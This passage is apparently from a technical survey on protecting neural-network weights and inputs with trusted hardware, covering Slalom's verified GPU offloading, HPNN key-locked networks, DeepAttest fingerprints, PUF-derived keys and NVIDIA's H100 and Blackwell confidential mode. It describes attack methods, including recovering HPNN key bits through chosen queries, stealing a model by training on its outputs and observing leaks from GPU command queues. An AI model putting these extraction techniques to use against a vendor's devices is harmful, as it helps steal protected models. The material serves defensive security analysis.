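Suppose the GPU returns 51 instead of 50. The TEE picks s = (2, 3) and computes Z·s = (104, 239) from the GPU's answer. It then computes X·s = (28, 38) and W·(X·s) = (104, 236) from the original matrices. The second entries differ, so the TEE rejects the answer.

The check would have missed the error with s = (1, 0), which multiplies the column with the wrong number by zero, so both sides come to (19, 43). If the TEE picks each entry of s at random from the digits 0 to 9, it misses this error one time in ten.

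The same limit applies to any error. Let D be the difference between Z and the true product. If D isn't zero, at least one of its rows has a non-zero entry, say in column j. The check passes only if that row times s comes to zero. Once the TEE has chosen all the other entries of s, at most one value of the jth entry can make this happen. So if the TEE picks each entry from N equally likely values, and repeats the whole check k times, then:

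probability of missing an error ≤ 1/Nᵏ

With a million possible values and two repetitions, this probability is one in a trillion, however powerful the attacker is, as long as the GPU has no access to s when it answers.

If X is a single column x, the check as written requires the TEE to multiply W by a vector, which is the computation it was meant to offload. Because the weights are fixed, the TEE can instead multiply a secret row vector s by W once, in advance, and keep the result. For each answer z, it then tests whether s·z = (s·W)·x, which takes 2n multiplications instead of n².

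### Hiding the input from the GPU

Freivalds' check shows that the answer is right but doesn't hide the hospital's scan from the GPU. For that, the TEE adds a random mask r to the input x and sends the sum. Matrix multiplication is linear, so it can remove the mask's effect afterwards:

W·(x + r) − W·r = W·x

Slalom first converts the network's numbers to integers and does the arithmetic modulo a large prime, so results wrap around like the hours on a clock. This makes every masked value equally likely, whatever the input. For example, with a weight of 3, an input of 4, a mask of 99 and the prime 101, the GPU receives 4 + 99 = 103, which wraps around to 2. It returns 3 × 2 = 6. The TEE has already computed 3 × 99 = 297, which wraps around to 95. It subtracts this from 6 to get −89, which wraps around to 12, the correct value of 3 × 4.

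Tramèr and Boneh built Slalom with an Intel SGX enclave and a GPU and tested it on VGG-16 and versions of MobileNet and ResNet. It processed 6 to 20 times as many inputs per second with the check alone as when everything ran in the enclave, and 4 to 11 times as many with both the check and masking.

To remove the mask, the TEE needs W·r, which takes as much work to compute as W·x. It also needs a fresh mask for every layer of every input, because the GPU could subtract two inputs with the same mask and learn their difference. Slalom therefore still does the slow multiplication, but in advance, when nobody is waiting for a result. This suits a service with quiet hours better than one that is busy all day. It doesn't suit training, because the weights change at every step and the TEE would have to recompute W·r each time.

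A more basic limit is that Slalom exposes the weights to the GPU, so it can't protect the scanner company's model from a customer who owns the GPU. It can still protect the hospital's scans from a cloud provider and show that the provider ran the right model.

Language models add a difficulty of their own. Their attention layers multiply two matrices, Q and K, that both come from the user's text. With a mask on each, the GPU would compute:

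(Q + R)·(K + S) = Q·K + Q·S + R·K + R·S

The TEE can prepare R·S in advance, but not the two middle terms, because they depend on the text. Freivalds' check still works for these layers, so the TEE could verify attention on the GPU even though it couldn't hide the data this way.

DarKnight, which Lee and colleagues list among the later systems, also sends masked data to untrusted GPUs and does the rest in a TEE. It avoids preparing W·r by mixing several inputs together. In a simplified version with two scans, x₁ and x₂, the TEE sends out three mixtures:

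m₁ = x₁ + x₂ + r

m₂ = x₁ + 2x₂ + r

m₃ = x₁ + x₂ + 2r

The GPUs multiply each mixture by W. Subtracting the first result from the second gives W·x₂, subtracting the first from the third gives W·r, and W·x₁ follows from those. Nobody has to calculate anything in advance, so the method also works for training. But m₂ − m₁ is x₂, so the mixtures have to go to different GPUs that don't share their inputs. This is hard to guarantee when one cloud provider owns all the GPUs.

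Other researchers have designed systems that treat the GPU as trusted, and Lee and colleagues describe three of them. Graviton changes the GPU so that it can isolate one customer's work from the rest of the machine. HIX protects the path between the GPU and a TEE on the main processor. HETEE keeps ordinary GPUs but puts them in a hardened chassis with a security controller, which moves the boundary of the trusted hardware from the chip package to the chassis.

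## How can a model be tied to one device?

A company that ships a model inside a product has to assume that somebody will copy the model file. A customer can remove the drive from a scanner, for example, and run an unprotected file on any suitable computer. Tying the model to a device means making a copied file useless without an authorised chip.

The standard way to tie a model to one device is to encrypt the weights once with a model key, then encrypt that short key separately for each device. The chip then needs either enough protected memory to hold the decrypted weights or an engine that decrypts them as they arrive. Many accelerators have neither, and some researchers have looked for locking methods that need fewer resources and leave the weights unencrypted.

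### A network trained around a secret key

*Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) proposed the Hardware Protected Neural Network, or HPNN. The model's owner chooses a secret key, trains the network with that key in place, and publishes the weights on a public model-sharing site. Only a chip with the key inside can run the network properly.

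Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), give the rule. The company selects some of the network's neurons and assigns each a key bit K, which decides whether the chip reverses the sign of the neuron's sum:

z = (−1)ᴷ · (w·x + b)

output = max(z, 0)

Here x is the input, w the weights and b a constant called the bias. The second line is the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero.

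A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 1 computes the sum 2·3 − 1·2 + 1 = 5 for the inputs 3 and 2. If the key bit K is 0, the neuron outputs 5. If K is 1, the chip changes the sum to −5 and the neuron outputs 0. The key stays fixed during training, so the weights adapt to it, and a chip with the wrong key passes wrong values to every later layer.

Without the key, accuracy fell by 73.22 to 80.17% across the networks and datasets that Chakraborty and colleagues tested. If these are percentage points, a ten-class network that started at 90% would end up close to random guessing. They also tested whether a thief could repair the locked network by fine-tuning it (training it further on some data). According to Li and colleagues, this took more computation than training a new network from scratch.

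A thief who learns the key can remove this lock, though. Reversing the sign of a neuron's sum has the same effect as reversing the signs of its weights and bias, so the thief can rewrite the file as an ordinary network that runs on any machine.

### Finding the key one bit at a time

Li and colleagues showed how to get the key without opening the chip. Their attacker has what a dishonest customer would have: the published file and a working device whose inputs they can choose and whose numerical outputs they can see.

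The attack uses the point where ReLU switches between zero and a positive value. In the example, the inputs 1 and 3 make the sum 2 − 3 + 1 = 0. The thief can calculate this point from the file, because reversing the sign of zero changes nothing. The thief then raises the first input to 1.1, which makes the sum 0.2. If K is 0, the neuron outputs 0.2 and the device's answer changes slightly. If K is 1, the neuron still outputs 0 and the answer doesn't change. Lowering the input to 0.9 confirms the result, because then the neuron outputs a positive value only if K is 1.

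In a real network, the thief has to find a change to the input that affects one neuron and leaves the rest of its layer alone, which means solving a set of linear equations, layer by layer. These sometimes have no solution, typically when a layer has more neurons than an earlier one. The attack then treats the missing key bits as adjustable numbers between −1 and 1 and trains them until a copy of the network gives the same outputs as the device. Before moving on, it checks that the next layer's switching points are where they should be, given the recovered bits. If they aren't, it tries flipping the least certain bits.

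The attack recovered every key bit in all twelve tests, which covered four networks with three key sizes each. A small network with a 128-bit key took 444 queries and about a third of a second. The image classifier ResNet-18 with a 196-bit key took 122,744 queries and 21 minutes. A scanner that answers one query per second would need about 34 hours to answer that many.

The same tests showed that a wrong key doesn't always reduce accuracy much. ResNet-18 scored 95.2% with the right 196-bit key and an average of 94.9% with random wrong ones. A vision transformer, a larger image network, fell from 98.9% to 98.0%. This is probably because the key locks only 196 neurons, a small share of a large network. The small network had only 320 hidden neurons, so its 128-bit key locked 40% of them, and a wrong key cut its accuracy from 98.1% to 7.5%. A company that used HPNN would need to measure the loss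 of accuracy on its own model, because a thief who can get 94.9% without the right key has little reason to look for it.

HPNN as published therefore doesn't protect a model from an attacker who owns a working device. Changing the design might slow the attack. The device could show only the name of the diagnosis, which would hide tiny changes in its outputs, or the model could use a smoother function than ReLU, without a sharp switching point, as many language models do. Li and colleagues changed the vision transformer to use ReLU. They argue that their method would also defeat locks that use a different operation or alter single weights, which is plausible, but they tested it only on locks that flip signs.

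### Swapped filters and scrambled weights

HPNN also requires a new round of training for each new key, so the practical choice is to give every customer the same key, and one leaked key then unlocks every copy. *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation* (Goldstein, Patil and colleagues, 2021) avoids retraining by swapping parts of a finished network. A public list names pairs of filters (the small blocks of weights that detect patterns in an image), and each bit of the key determines whether the company has swapped one pair. The chip swaps those pairs back as it loads the weights.

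With a 32-bit key, swapping whole filters cut accuracy by about 17% on ResNet-18 and 62% on the larger ResNet-50. Swapping single rows or columns within filters cut it by at most 2%, with keys of up to 64 bits. Goldstein and colleagues present this smaller loss as a "stealth" option, since a thief may not notice that the model is locked. That seems a poor idea for a medical scanner, because patients would get wrong diagnoses. The scheme withstood brute force and a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps and recombines the best guesses. But Li and colleagues consider locks of this type vulnerable to removal, because the key isn't used to train the weights.

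Researchers have returned to scrambled weights for language models, which are often too large to run inside a TEE. The TEE and an untrusted GPU divide the work as in Slalom, except that the GPU gets scrambled weights and the TEE keeps the secret for unscrambling them. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, found that the fast scrambling methods share a weakness, because shuffling or rescaling the weight vectors doesn't change their directions. If the company built its model from a public one, as many do, a thief can use those directions to match the scrambled vectors to the public originals.

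*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a statistical weakness in earlier methods and proposed a mask that covers every weight. It reports that inference with the mask took 1.49 times as long as normal, compared with 112 times as long when everything ran in the TEE. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues) still describes the existing fast schemes as insecure and the secure ones as slow, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports flaws in another group of designs.

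### A mark that the device looks for

*DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for device makers that lets a device run only models carrying that device's mark. It suits a maker who sells hardware cheaply, earns money from approved models, and doesn't want customers to load a competitor's models.

The maker gives each device a code of v bits, c₁ to c_v, and turns each bit into +1 or −1 (b = 2c − 1). The maker also generates v secret vectors at right angles to each other, u₁ to u_v, and combines them into a fingerprint:

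f = b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + … + b_v·u_v

To put the fingerprint into a network, the maker averages the weights of a chosen layer into a shorter vector w and multiplies it by a secret matrix X. The maker then fine-tunes the network with an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L = L₀ + γ · mean((f − X·w)²)

L₀ is the network's normal loss, and γ sets how strongly training favours the mark. Many sets of weights work about equally well, and the extra term steers training towards one in which X·w is close to f. In tests with 31-bit codes, this hardly affected accuracy. For example, the accuracy of the image classifier MobileNet fell from 85.83% to 85.75%.

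The device keeps its code and the secret vectors in the TEE. It checks the mark when a network starts, when the operating system reports a change to the memory holding the weights, and whenever a secure timer runs out. The timer is needed because an attacker may control the operating system. For each check, the TEE copies in the marked weights, computes X·w and multiplies the result by each secret vector. A value near +1 gives a code bit of 1, and a value near −1 gives 0. The network may run only if every bit matches the device's code. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the values −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, +1, +1 give 0010111, which matches the device's code.

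With a check every 100 images on average, inference took 7.2% longer on an Intel processor with SGX and 4.4% longer on a simulated GPU. The smallest networks raised these average slowdowns. In a later article, *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design* (2023), Chen and colleagues reported slowdowns of 0.7% for the large classifier VGG-16 and 1.9% for MobileNet. Running a whole network inside the TEE made it about 12 times slower.

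The check takes little computation partly because it covers only about a tenth of the weights. DeepAttest shuffles the weights in memory so that an attacker doesn't know which ones carry the mark. Chen and colleagues estimate that an attacker who overwrites at least 4% of the memory at random escapes detection at most one time in ten. Smaller changes are more likely to go undetected, and HAMLOCK showed that altering a single neuron can be enough for a backdoor. Because the check averages the marked weights, an attacker can also raise one and lower another in the same average by the same amount without changing w or the mark. A signed hash of the whole file would catch both kinds of change, but the TEE would have to read all the weights.

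DeepAttest also does little to protect a company's model, because the weights are readable and the marked network works as well as the original on any machine that doesn't check for marks. *AttestLLM* (2025) extends the approach to language models with billions of weights by placing the mark in the values the network computes as it runs, but it too is meant to control which models a device accepts.

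### Keys from manufacturing flaws

What the AEGIS team called a physical random function is now usually called a physical unclonable function, or PUF. It gives a chip a secret that nobody has to store. A common type uses SRAM, the fast memory inside most chips. Each SRAM cell has two matching halves that oppose each other, but manufacturing never makes them exactly equal. When the power comes on, the stronger half determines whether the cell settles on 0 or 1. Most cells settle the same way every time, and the pattern differs from chip to chip.

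Before such a chip can produce a key, the factory has to enrol it by recording the pattern and picking out the reliable cells. Li and Merchant (2026) describe one quick method in *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI*. The factory writes a 1 to every cell, briefly cuts the power, and selects the cells that have flipped, since these tend strongly towards 0.

Some cells still give a different answer from one start to the next, because of heat, ageing or chance, and a cryptographic key with one wrong bit is useless. A fuzzy extractor solves this with error correction. In a simple version, the factory picks a secret bit s, repeats it five times, and combines it with the pattern of five cells:

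helper = pattern ⊕ (s, s, s, s, s)

Suppose s is 1 and the pattern is 10110. The helper data is then 01001, which the chip can keep in ordinary memory. At a later start, one cell has the wrong value, so the pattern is 10100. Combining this with the helper data gives 11101. The majority is 1, which is the correct bit.

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) estimates an error rate of 5% for an SRAM PUF. If errors are independent, five cells per bit are too few at that rate, because a 128-bit key would come out wrong at about one start in seven. Using eleven cells per bit lowers this to about one in 1,300 but requires 1,408 cells. Real designs use more efficient codes.

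The helper data can leak information about the secret. If a chip's cells come up as 1 more often than 0, helper data of 00000 probably means the pattern was 11111 and the secret bit was 1. Li and Merchant found that few studies measure how much of the secret stays hidden after this kind of leak.

The locks described above can also use PUF keys. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *RBNN*, trained one set of one-bit weights to do up to seven unrelated tasks, depending on the order in which the chip arranges the weights. Accuracy stayed within 1% of that of separate networks. The order depends on a user's key and a key from the device's SRAM, so a company can sell each task separately for each device. *Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (2025) applies PUF keys to chips that do arithmetic inside the memory holding the weights.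 It assumes the attacker can reverse engineer the chip and read the stored weights, which the trusted-chip assumption rules out, but it still relies on the PUF staying secret.

### Adding a PUF by software

Most devices already in use have no circuit designed as a PUF. Li and Merchant reviewed 37 designs that get one from existing parts through software alone, and compared how quickly they respond and whether they work while the device is running:

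| Source of the pattern | Response time | Available at run time? | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SRAM start-up values | Milliseconds to seconds | No, only at start-up | Needs a restart |
| SRAM errors at low voltage | About 125 ms | Yes | Needs control of the voltage |
| DRAM start-up values | Minutes | No | Needs a restart |
| DRAM cells that fade without refreshing | About 1–6 minutes | In some designs | Slow |
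| DRAM bits flipped by repeated access to nearby rows | About 1–2 minutes | Yes | Slow, and ageing affects it |
| DRAM errors when read too fast | About 3–90 ms | Yes | Needs fine control of memory timing |
| Flash memory disturbed by repeated writing | Minutes | Yes | Wears out the memory |
| Timing errors in processors and other circuits | Microseconds | Mostly unreported | Not shown on an unmodified commercial processor |
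| Motion sensors | Seconds | Yes | Somebody has to move the device |

Reading DRAM too fast looks like the most practical of these ways to derive a key at run time, if the device's maker allows software to change the memory timing. Li and Merchant say the response should take no longer than an inference, but that seems stricter than necessary. A scanner that loads its model once each morning could derive its key from the SRAM start-up pattern and keep it in a protected register until evening.

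The bigger problem is that an attacker who controls the operating system or firmware may be able to query the PUF as often as they like and record its responses, as Li and Merchant warn. This level of control is normally part of the threat model for deployed networks. A software PUF therefore protects a model against somebody who copies the file to another machine, but not necessarily against the device's owner. To keep the owner out, read-only boot code would have to derive the key and then block access to the PUF, as it does with a fused device secret.

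Clifford and colleagues tried fingerprints that need even less from the hardware. One is the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to add a series of numbers, which they hash to get an AES key for the weights. The count has at most 20 bits, so one processor could try every possibility on a small ResNet-18 in about three and a half days. They raised this to about 16 days by reshaping the weights before encryption so that a wrong key also gives plausible numbers, which forces a thief to run each candidate network. But GPUs of the same model share a count, and so do some different models, such as Nvidia's RTX 3090 and RTX A6000, so a thief with access to a matching GPU can get the key without guessing.

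Clifford and colleagues also tried "soft" locks, which train a network to fail in number formats that work best on other hardware. A ResNet-18 locked to 16-bit numbers kept 90% accuracy, but lost 62 percentage points when converted to 8-bit integers. A thief can avoid the loss by imitating the authorised format in software, but this roughly halved the speed of a 2.7-billion-weight language model. Retraining for about five epochs (passes through the training data) removed most of the damage from some of these locks, and in a few cases adding random noise to the weights was enough. The researchers acknowledge that a knowledgeable attacker could get around all their locks.

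### A stolen key, a fine-tuned copy and an imitation

For a company that wants to keep its weights secret, encryption under a device key is the best of these methods, and a PUF is one way to supply the key. The methods compare like this:

| Protection | Attacker reads the key from the chip | Attacker fine-tunes the stolen file | Attacker copies the model through its outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
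| Key-dependent network (HPNN) | Can rewrite the file to run anywhere | Costs more than starting afresh in the HPNN test, but a large network may need little repair | No protection, and the outputs can reveal the key |
| Mark checked by a TEE (DeepAttest) | Can put the mark on other models | Works on any machine without the check | No protection |
| Encryption under a stored key | Can decrypt the file | Has nothing usable to fine-tune | No protection |
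| Encryption under a PUF key | Can decrypt the file | Has nothing usable to fine-tune | No protection |

The fuse-reading attack on the RP2350 worked on an unpowered chip, but it would not work on a PUF, which holds no key while the chip is off. An attacker has to get the key from a running chip, for example by causing a fault that re-enables debugging or by measuring power use while the chip corrects errors. A rebuilt key is as exposed as any other key in use. A PUF also adds the risk that its cells will drift too far with age, leaving the scanner unable to decrypt its own model.

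HPNN's one advantage over plain file encryption is that the weights stay locked in external memory while the network runs. An accelerator with a memory encryption engine, such as GuardNN, also does this, and far more securely. HPNN therefore makes sense only for chips that have room for a key and some sign-flipping circuits but not for AES. Even on those chips, publishing the locked weights helps the attacker. Li and colleagues note that the best earlier attack without the locked weights needed more than two million queries to recover part of a network with under 1,000 neurons. Their own attack, which used the locked weights, unlocked much larger networks in fewer than 130,000 queries.

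A thief who only wants a product that works about as well doesn't need the exact weights. They can feed the scanner a large number of images, record its diagnoses, and train a new network to give the same answers. None of these methods prevents such copying, because an authorised chip has to answer its customer. A cap on queries wouldn't help much. A busy hospital may legitimately run 200 scans a day, so a cap that allows for this would also let a dishonest customer collect 73,000 labelled examples a year.

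## How do cloud GPUs and phones apply these assumptions?

Most protected accelerators in the research literature exist only as simulations. NVIDIA has sold a real one since the H100, a data-centre GPU from its Hopper generation with a confidential mode, and the newer Blackwell generation has the same mode. The GPU works with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and most existing AI software runs on the pair without changes. NVIDIA keeps much of the design secret, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from patents, talks, forum posts and experiments with the only open-source part of the software.

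### What the GPU's attacker may do

The attacker is the cloud provider, or somebody who has taken over its systems. According to Gu and colleagues, this attacker controls the host's operating system and hypervisor. The attacker can reflash the GPU's firmware, change its settings, reassign it to another virtual machine, and record or alter traffic on PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPU. The attacker can also pull the GPU out of the server, but that only stops the service, and the threat model doesn't cover availability.

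The threat model excludes "decapsulating the GPU package and probing the internal interconnect" between the GPU's cores and its memory. Gu and colleagues describe such attacks as "highly impractical in real-world scenarios", but give no estimate of what one would cost.

NVIDIA is less precise about which physical attacks it covers. Its white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) promises protection against "basic" physical attacks, such as an interposer on the PCIe or memory bus, and excludes "sophisticated" ones. It doesn't define the boundary between the two, so a voltage glitch could count as either.

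### From the fused key to an encrypted channel

Several small processors inside the GPU share the security work. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and takes commands from the driver, the software in the virtual machine that operates the GPU. A third processor, SEC2, was designed for confidential mode. Copy engines move data in and out of the GPU.

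Secure boot follows the same order. Read-only code checks the FSP's firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip checks it too. The FSP then verifies NVIDIA's signature on the GSP's firmware, which the driver supplies. Gu and colleagues assume that the GSP checks SEC2 in a similar way, but this happens inside the GPU and can't be observed from outside. Secure boot stops edited firmware but may still accept an old, flawed version, so the virtual machine also needs an attestation report.

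That report relies on a key installed at the factory. In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, NVIDIA says it fuses a private signing key into each GPU and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host. In NVIDIA's patents, only SEC2 can access the device's identity key, and SEC2 produces the reports. In a company presentation, the FSP produces them instead. The difference has little effect on security, because both processors are in the trusted computing base.

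Before any work starts, the driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices and setting up encryption. Each side sends the other a value computed from a private number. Both can then compute the same secret, but someone who records the exchange can't. They derive all their other keys from this secret. In a later talk, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) counted 44 of these keys on the H100. Six protect traffic with the GSP and six protect traffic to SEC2. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines, each with one key per direction for the operating system and one per direction for ordinary programs.

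The virtual machine then asks for the signed report, which lists the GPU's identity, firmware measurements and security settings, and compares it with NVIDIA's reference values. The driver won't accept work until somebody sets a "ready" flag. NVIDIA's attestation software sets it after a successful check, but according to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), users can also set it by hand, so a careless customer can skip attestation on a GPU too. Customers who do run the check still depend on the processor as well as the GPU, since attackers who broke the processor's TEE have been able to borrow a genuine GPU's attestation.

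In confidential mode, the GPU sets aside most of its memory, 90% in one example, as a protected region. A firewall stops the host from reading or writing that region. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the attacker can read.

Suppose software in a hospital's virtual machine sends a scan to the GPU for analysis. The software encrypts the scan in private memory and copies the ciphertext to the staging buffer. A copy engine fetches it, checks its authentication tag and decrypts it into the protected region. Both ends also count the messages and use the count in the encryption to prevent replay. The result returns the same way, encrypted with a different key.

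The scan and the weights are unencrypted inside the protected region, and the GPU works on them at full speed. Once a computing unit on the GPU has accessed the region, the hardware blocks that unit from memory outside the region. A faulty program therefore can't simply write the weights to memory the host can read.

### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues tested how well this works on H100s. They modified the driver to record what crossed the PCIe connection, and looked at the same memory from the hypervisor, as an attacker would. They found six paths:

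| Path | What has protection | What remains exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands to the GSP | The contents | Queue positions, sequence numbers and message lengths |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The contents | Timing, which separates large transfers from small ones |
| Reports of memory errors | The contents | A pointer that moves whenever an error occurs |
| Automatic movement of data between processor and GPU memory | The contents and most of the command queues | The queue that sets up the others |
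| Orders to wipe freed memory | A signature prevents changes to the orders | The orders themselves, and the signal that a wipe has finished |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs | Bulk data, and probably commands | Unclear, because the software is closed |

On the first path, the driver and the GSP exchange commands through queues in unprotected memory, and a table lists the address of every page the queues use. The table's first entry is its own address, so an attacker can find it among many gigabytes of memory by checking the start of each 4,096-byte page for a number that equals the page's address. The attacker can then use the table to find the queues and watch the commands.

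They can also change the pointers that mark which command is next. Gu and colleagues warn that this could make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands, although they don't report carrying out such an attack.

The timing leak is smaller. In 4,394 recorded transfers, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. An observer could distinguish these two groups but learn little else.

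The wiping path has a gap because SEC2 can decrypt data but can't encrypt it. SEC2 therefore sends its "finished" signal unprotected, and an attacker could alter it. In principle, the driver might then treat some GPU memory as wiped when it wasn't. The attacker would still need a way past the firewall to read what was left there.

Gu and colleagues also read the GPU's 16-megabyte space of control registers from the host, four bytes at a time. Of about 4.2 million reads, 7.94% returned a non-zero value in normal mode, but only 1,042 (about 0.025%) did in confidential mode. NVIDIA hasn't published what those remaining registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether they are harmless.

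The CUDA path carries the weights and prompts, but Gu and colleagues could examine it less than any other path. They saw the driver hand out encryption keys for it but had to guess parts of the rest. A performance study, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), provides some evidence that the path is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 gigabytes from a GPU to the host and counted the calls to the decryption software. Those calls covered 8.44 gigabytes, so the bulk data did pass through encryption.

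Gu and colleagues did not recover any weights or prompts in their experiments. They mostly found information about when the GPU does something and how much, plus a few signals that an attacker could tamper with. They recommended encrypting the queue information as well and reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper doesn't mention a reply. Newer drivers have separate keys for the wiping path. One of these keys appears to be meant for encrypting the path's commands, but the driver doesn't use it yet.

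### Why HBM counts as inside the chip

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips beside the GPU, connected to it by thousands of fine wires that stay inside the package they share. An attacker can fit an interposer between a server's processor and its memory module because the module plugs into a socket, but HBM has no socket. Under the threat model, HBM counts as inside the chip because an attacker would have to open the package to reach the wires, and the model excludes that attack.

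For this reason, the H100 protects HBM with access rules and leaves its contents unencrypted. NVIDIA therefore doesn't need the tags, counters and hash trees whose overhead researchers have worked hard to reduce. However, an attacker who reached the wires could read the weights directly, and no cryptographic check would detect a change. A sealed package also doesn't necessarily stop software attacks on memory such as Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows.

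Researchers disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt HBM. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) write in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the B100 introduces HBM encryption, but they couldn't test the chip because no cloud provider offered it in confidential mode. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) say in *CLOAKLM* that weights sit in HBM as plaintext on both Hopper and Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid describe data in the B200's memory as encrypted, but their list of what confidential mode encrypts doesn't include HBM, and they did not test its security.

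NVIDIA's own documents suggest that data in HBM is stored as plaintext. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur presents encryption of the links between GPUs as a Blackwell feature and never mentions encrypted HBM. It does refer to keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could mean either that data in HBM is encrypted or that only transfers into it are.

In release notes from the same month, NVIDIA says that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips sit outside the GPU's package, encrypts traffic to "external video memory DRAM". The entry for the B200, which uses HBM inside the package, doesn't mention memory encryption. NVIDIA seems to encrypt traffic to memory outside the package and rely on the package itself to protect memory inside it. This is an inference from an omission, and a direct statement from NVIDIA about the B200 would be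 stronger evidence.

### From one GPU to a rack

When a large language model needs several GPUs, the system's designers must decide whether to trust the wires between them. NVIDIA's first confidential computing software avoided this decision by allowing only one GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA then added Protected PCIe, a mode that gives a virtual machine eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches that connect them. This mode encrypts traffic on PCIe but not on NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, because encryption would have slowed NVLink too much.

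Protected PCIe therefore requires more trust from customers than the usual trusted-chip assumption does. NVLink runs outside the GPU packages, in a server that the cloud provider can open, and someone who tapped it could read the model's intermediate results. Blackwell removes the need for this extra trust by encrypting NVLink in hardware for up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA says in *Confidential AI Solutions* that its next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends a single protected domain to 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

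With a compatible processor, Blackwell can also work without the staging buffer, because the PCIe hardware encrypts the connection and the GPU accesses the virtual machine's private memory directly. However, Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used staging buffers for both generations, and that Linux gained its first support for the new method in February 2026.

### What confidential inference costs

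Published measurements of the slowdown range from about 1% to 40%. Chrapek and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 models on Intel processors and an H100. At Mozilla, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two other models on a rented H100. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divided the difference by the confidential figure. Relative to normal mode, throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5%, and that is how the table gives it:

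| Hardware | Measured by | Model | Throughput lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One Intel processor | Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2 | 5–11% |
| H100 with an AMD processor | Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| H100 with an Intel processor | Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| B200, tuned software | Asad and Grunseid | Several | About 1–3% |
| B200, standard software | Asad and Grunseid | Several | 30–40% |
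| B300 | NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |

The two B200 rows show that software settings can matter more than the hardware. Asad and Grunseid traced much of the slowdown to the encrypted command path. Sending the GPU a piece of work takes the processor about 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.5 in normal mode, and a language model may need hundreds of these submissions to produce one token.

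A test of this effect used a small artificial model that made 181 submissions per step. When the program sent them one by one, a step took 6,358 microseconds in confidential mode and 2,644 in normal mode. The extra 12 microseconds per submission account for about 2,200 of the 3,700 microseconds added, so something else must have added time too. When the program bundled all the work into a single submission, which NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, the step took 2,589 microseconds in confidential mode and 2,500 in normal mode.

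Encrypting NVLink traffic causes a separate slowdown. One large model lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight, because eight GPUs exchange more data. Training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower, and bundling the work doesn't remove that slowdown.

The two H100 results are harder to reconcile. The processors, models and workloads all differed, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure where the time went. In their tests, the first token also took 22–28% longer to arrive. Unsuitable software settings could account for part of the gap, but nobody has tested this on their set-up.

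Ordinary processors slow down for a different reason. Their memory is outside the package, so they encrypt it, and Chrapek and colleagues identify this encryption as a major cause. When they spread a model over two processors, the performance loss under Intel TDX grew to 12–24%, partly because the link between the processors is encrypted too. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, calculations inside a GPU's package were almost no slower. NVIDIA can offer confidential inference with so little slowdown partly because it assumes that nobody will open the package.

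A GPU isn't always the cheaper choice, however. For a small model that answered a few requests at a time, Chrapek and colleagues found that a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a confidential Intel processor. The prices evened out at about 128 simultaneous requests.

### When the phone's owner is the attacker

A phone that runs a company's model has the same problem as the medical scanner, because its owner may want to copy the weights.

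Most Android phones have a TEE called Arm TrustZone, which divides the processor's work into two worlds. Android and its apps run in the normal world, and a small separate operating system runs in the secure world, where it typically handles keys and fingerprints. The hardware labels every memory access as secure or non-secure and blocks non-secure accesses to secure memory. An app's requests to the secure world go through a small piece of trusted code that switches between the two.

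Splitting a phone's processor into a secure world and a normal world that runs Android works well for a fingerprint check but badly for a neural network. Phones run networks on an accelerator called an NPU, whose driver is large, often proprietary, and written for Android. If the driver stays in the normal world, an owner who has taken over Android can read the weights as they pass through it. Moving the driver into the secure world requires the chip maker's help and adds a lot of code to the trusted computing base. Running the network only on the secure world's processor cores avoids both problems but is slow.

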